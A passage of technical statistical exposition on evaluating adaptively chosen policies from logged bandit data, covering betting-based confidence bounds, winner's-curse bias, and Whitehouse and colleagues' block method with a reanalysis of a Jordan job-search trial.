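They tested their estimator on numbers from a very heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 1 and infinite variance. With 1,000 samples, its mean squared error was 0.06, compared with 1.02 for the ordinary average. Its bias stayed at about 0.16 however many samples they drew. A log with a floor and rewards between 0 and 1 can't have infinite variance, so the gain there would be much smaller. λ also has to suit the size of the weights. If the support system draws D with probability 0.0048, each success counts as 208, and with the test's λ of −0.1, the estimate for a true rate of 0.55 would be about 0.03.

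**Betting-based bounds** keep the weights and change the interval. To test whether a policy's value could be v, the analyst imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the value is higher. Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λₜ · (weighted reward − v)

where the gambler sets the stake λₜ between 0 and 1/v before seeing the round. If v is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The analyst therefore rejects any v at which it does, and the smallest surviving v is the lower bound. A huge weight can only add to the wealth, so the argument needs no floor. Applying the same test to failures gives an upper bound. Whitehouse and colleagues cite two groups, led by Karampatziakis and Waudby-Smith, for bounds that hold at every sample size and at every moment of the run.

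With D at a probability of 0.0048 and a typical log of 100,000 rounds, the best fixed bet gives bounds of about 0.47 and 0.62. The normal approximation gives 0.49 and 0.61. At a probability of 0.0001, the betting bounds are about 0.16 and 0.89, which are valid but provide little information about D.

Like the floor of √(ln(4N/δ)/(αT)), these methods protect against rare extreme weights. A designer who plans to use them can therefore go below that floor in a small share of contexts and accept a bias of at most that share. But if D had a probability of 0.001 for every user, clipping at 200 would turn an estimate of 0.55 into 0.11. Floors that come from a target standard error can't be lowered, even with these methods.

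### The value of a policy chosen from the same log

The methods so far estimate the value of a policy fixed in advance. After a run, the designer usually picks the policy with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high on average. Suppose two replies both succeed 50% of the time, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.01 each. The higher estimate is 0.006 too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of policies compared.

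Whitehouse and colleagues estimate how much the best policy in a class would gain over a baseline, such as random assignment or the current default. This tells a company whether a personalised policy would be worth its cost. Ties are the main difficulty. If many users respond equally well to two actions, many policies are equally good, and the usual theory for the estimate of the highest value doesn't give a normal distribution. Their method uses each record to judge only policies chosen before it:

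1. It divides the log into blocks, each about 1.5 times as long as the one before.
2. At the start of each block, it picks the policy with the highest estimate on all earlier records. If the floor falls as t^(−s), round t gets a weight of t^(−s) in this choice.
3. It uses the records of the new block to estimate that policy's gain over the baseline by inverse propensity weighting.
4. It averages these estimates, weighting each round by one over its estimated standard deviation.

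The early policies are slightly worse than the best one, which biases the result downwards. Whitehouse and colleagues proved that, for any fixed problem and any s below 1, this bias eventually becomes negligible compared with the standard error, even if there is more than one best policy. The proof doesn't show how long this takes.

In the paper's simulation, one action beat the other by 1 for 40% of users, lost by 1 for 30% and tied for the remaining 30%, so the best policy's true gain over random assignment was 0.35. The simulation ran ε-greedy with a floor of t^(−s)/2 for up to 15,000 rounds, 250 times per setting. For s up to 1/4, the paper's 95% intervals had about the right coverage and were narrower than those of methods that choose the policy on one half of the log and evaluate it on the other. At s = 1/2, coverage fell to between 77% and 82%. One of the split-half methods had better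 coverage there, but its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. Choosing and evaluating the policy on the same data gave coverage between 51% and 66%, and more data didn't help.

Reusing the data produced overestimates in a test based on 14,116 people's ratings of jokes. The system chose among six jokes, two of them identical. The true gain was 2.20 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but the method that used all the data twice gave average estimates between 2.46 and 3.73. Its intervals contained the true gain in 2% to 10% of runs.

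Whitehouse and colleagues then reanalysed Caria and colleagues' adaptive trial of job-search support in Jordan. The released data include 3,709 participants. The trial assigned Syrian refugees and Jordanians to a cash transfer, interview information, a planning aid or a control group, and gave every option a probability of at least 0.05. The original analysis used a Bayesian model that assumes a single best treatment for each type of participant. The table shows the estimated gain in employment over giving everyone the control, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

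| | Whitehouse and colleagues | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, six weeks | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) |
| All participants, two months | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| All participants, four months | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) |
| Syrians, two months | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) |

The Bayesian estimates may be too high because the data don't show that any treatment is uniquely best, and the new estimates may be too low because they include the early policies. Of the nine new intervals, only the one for Syrians at two months excludes zero. If there were no gains and the nine intervals were independent, at least one would lie entirely above zero about 20% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

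The choice of baseline also affects whether the floor can fall. Under the conditions that Whitehouse and colleagues list, it can fall if the baseline gives every action some probability, or if there are only two actions. The support system has five replies, and its natural baseline, "always A", gives four of them no probability. For that comparison, the designer should keep the floor fixed, as the Jordan trial did.
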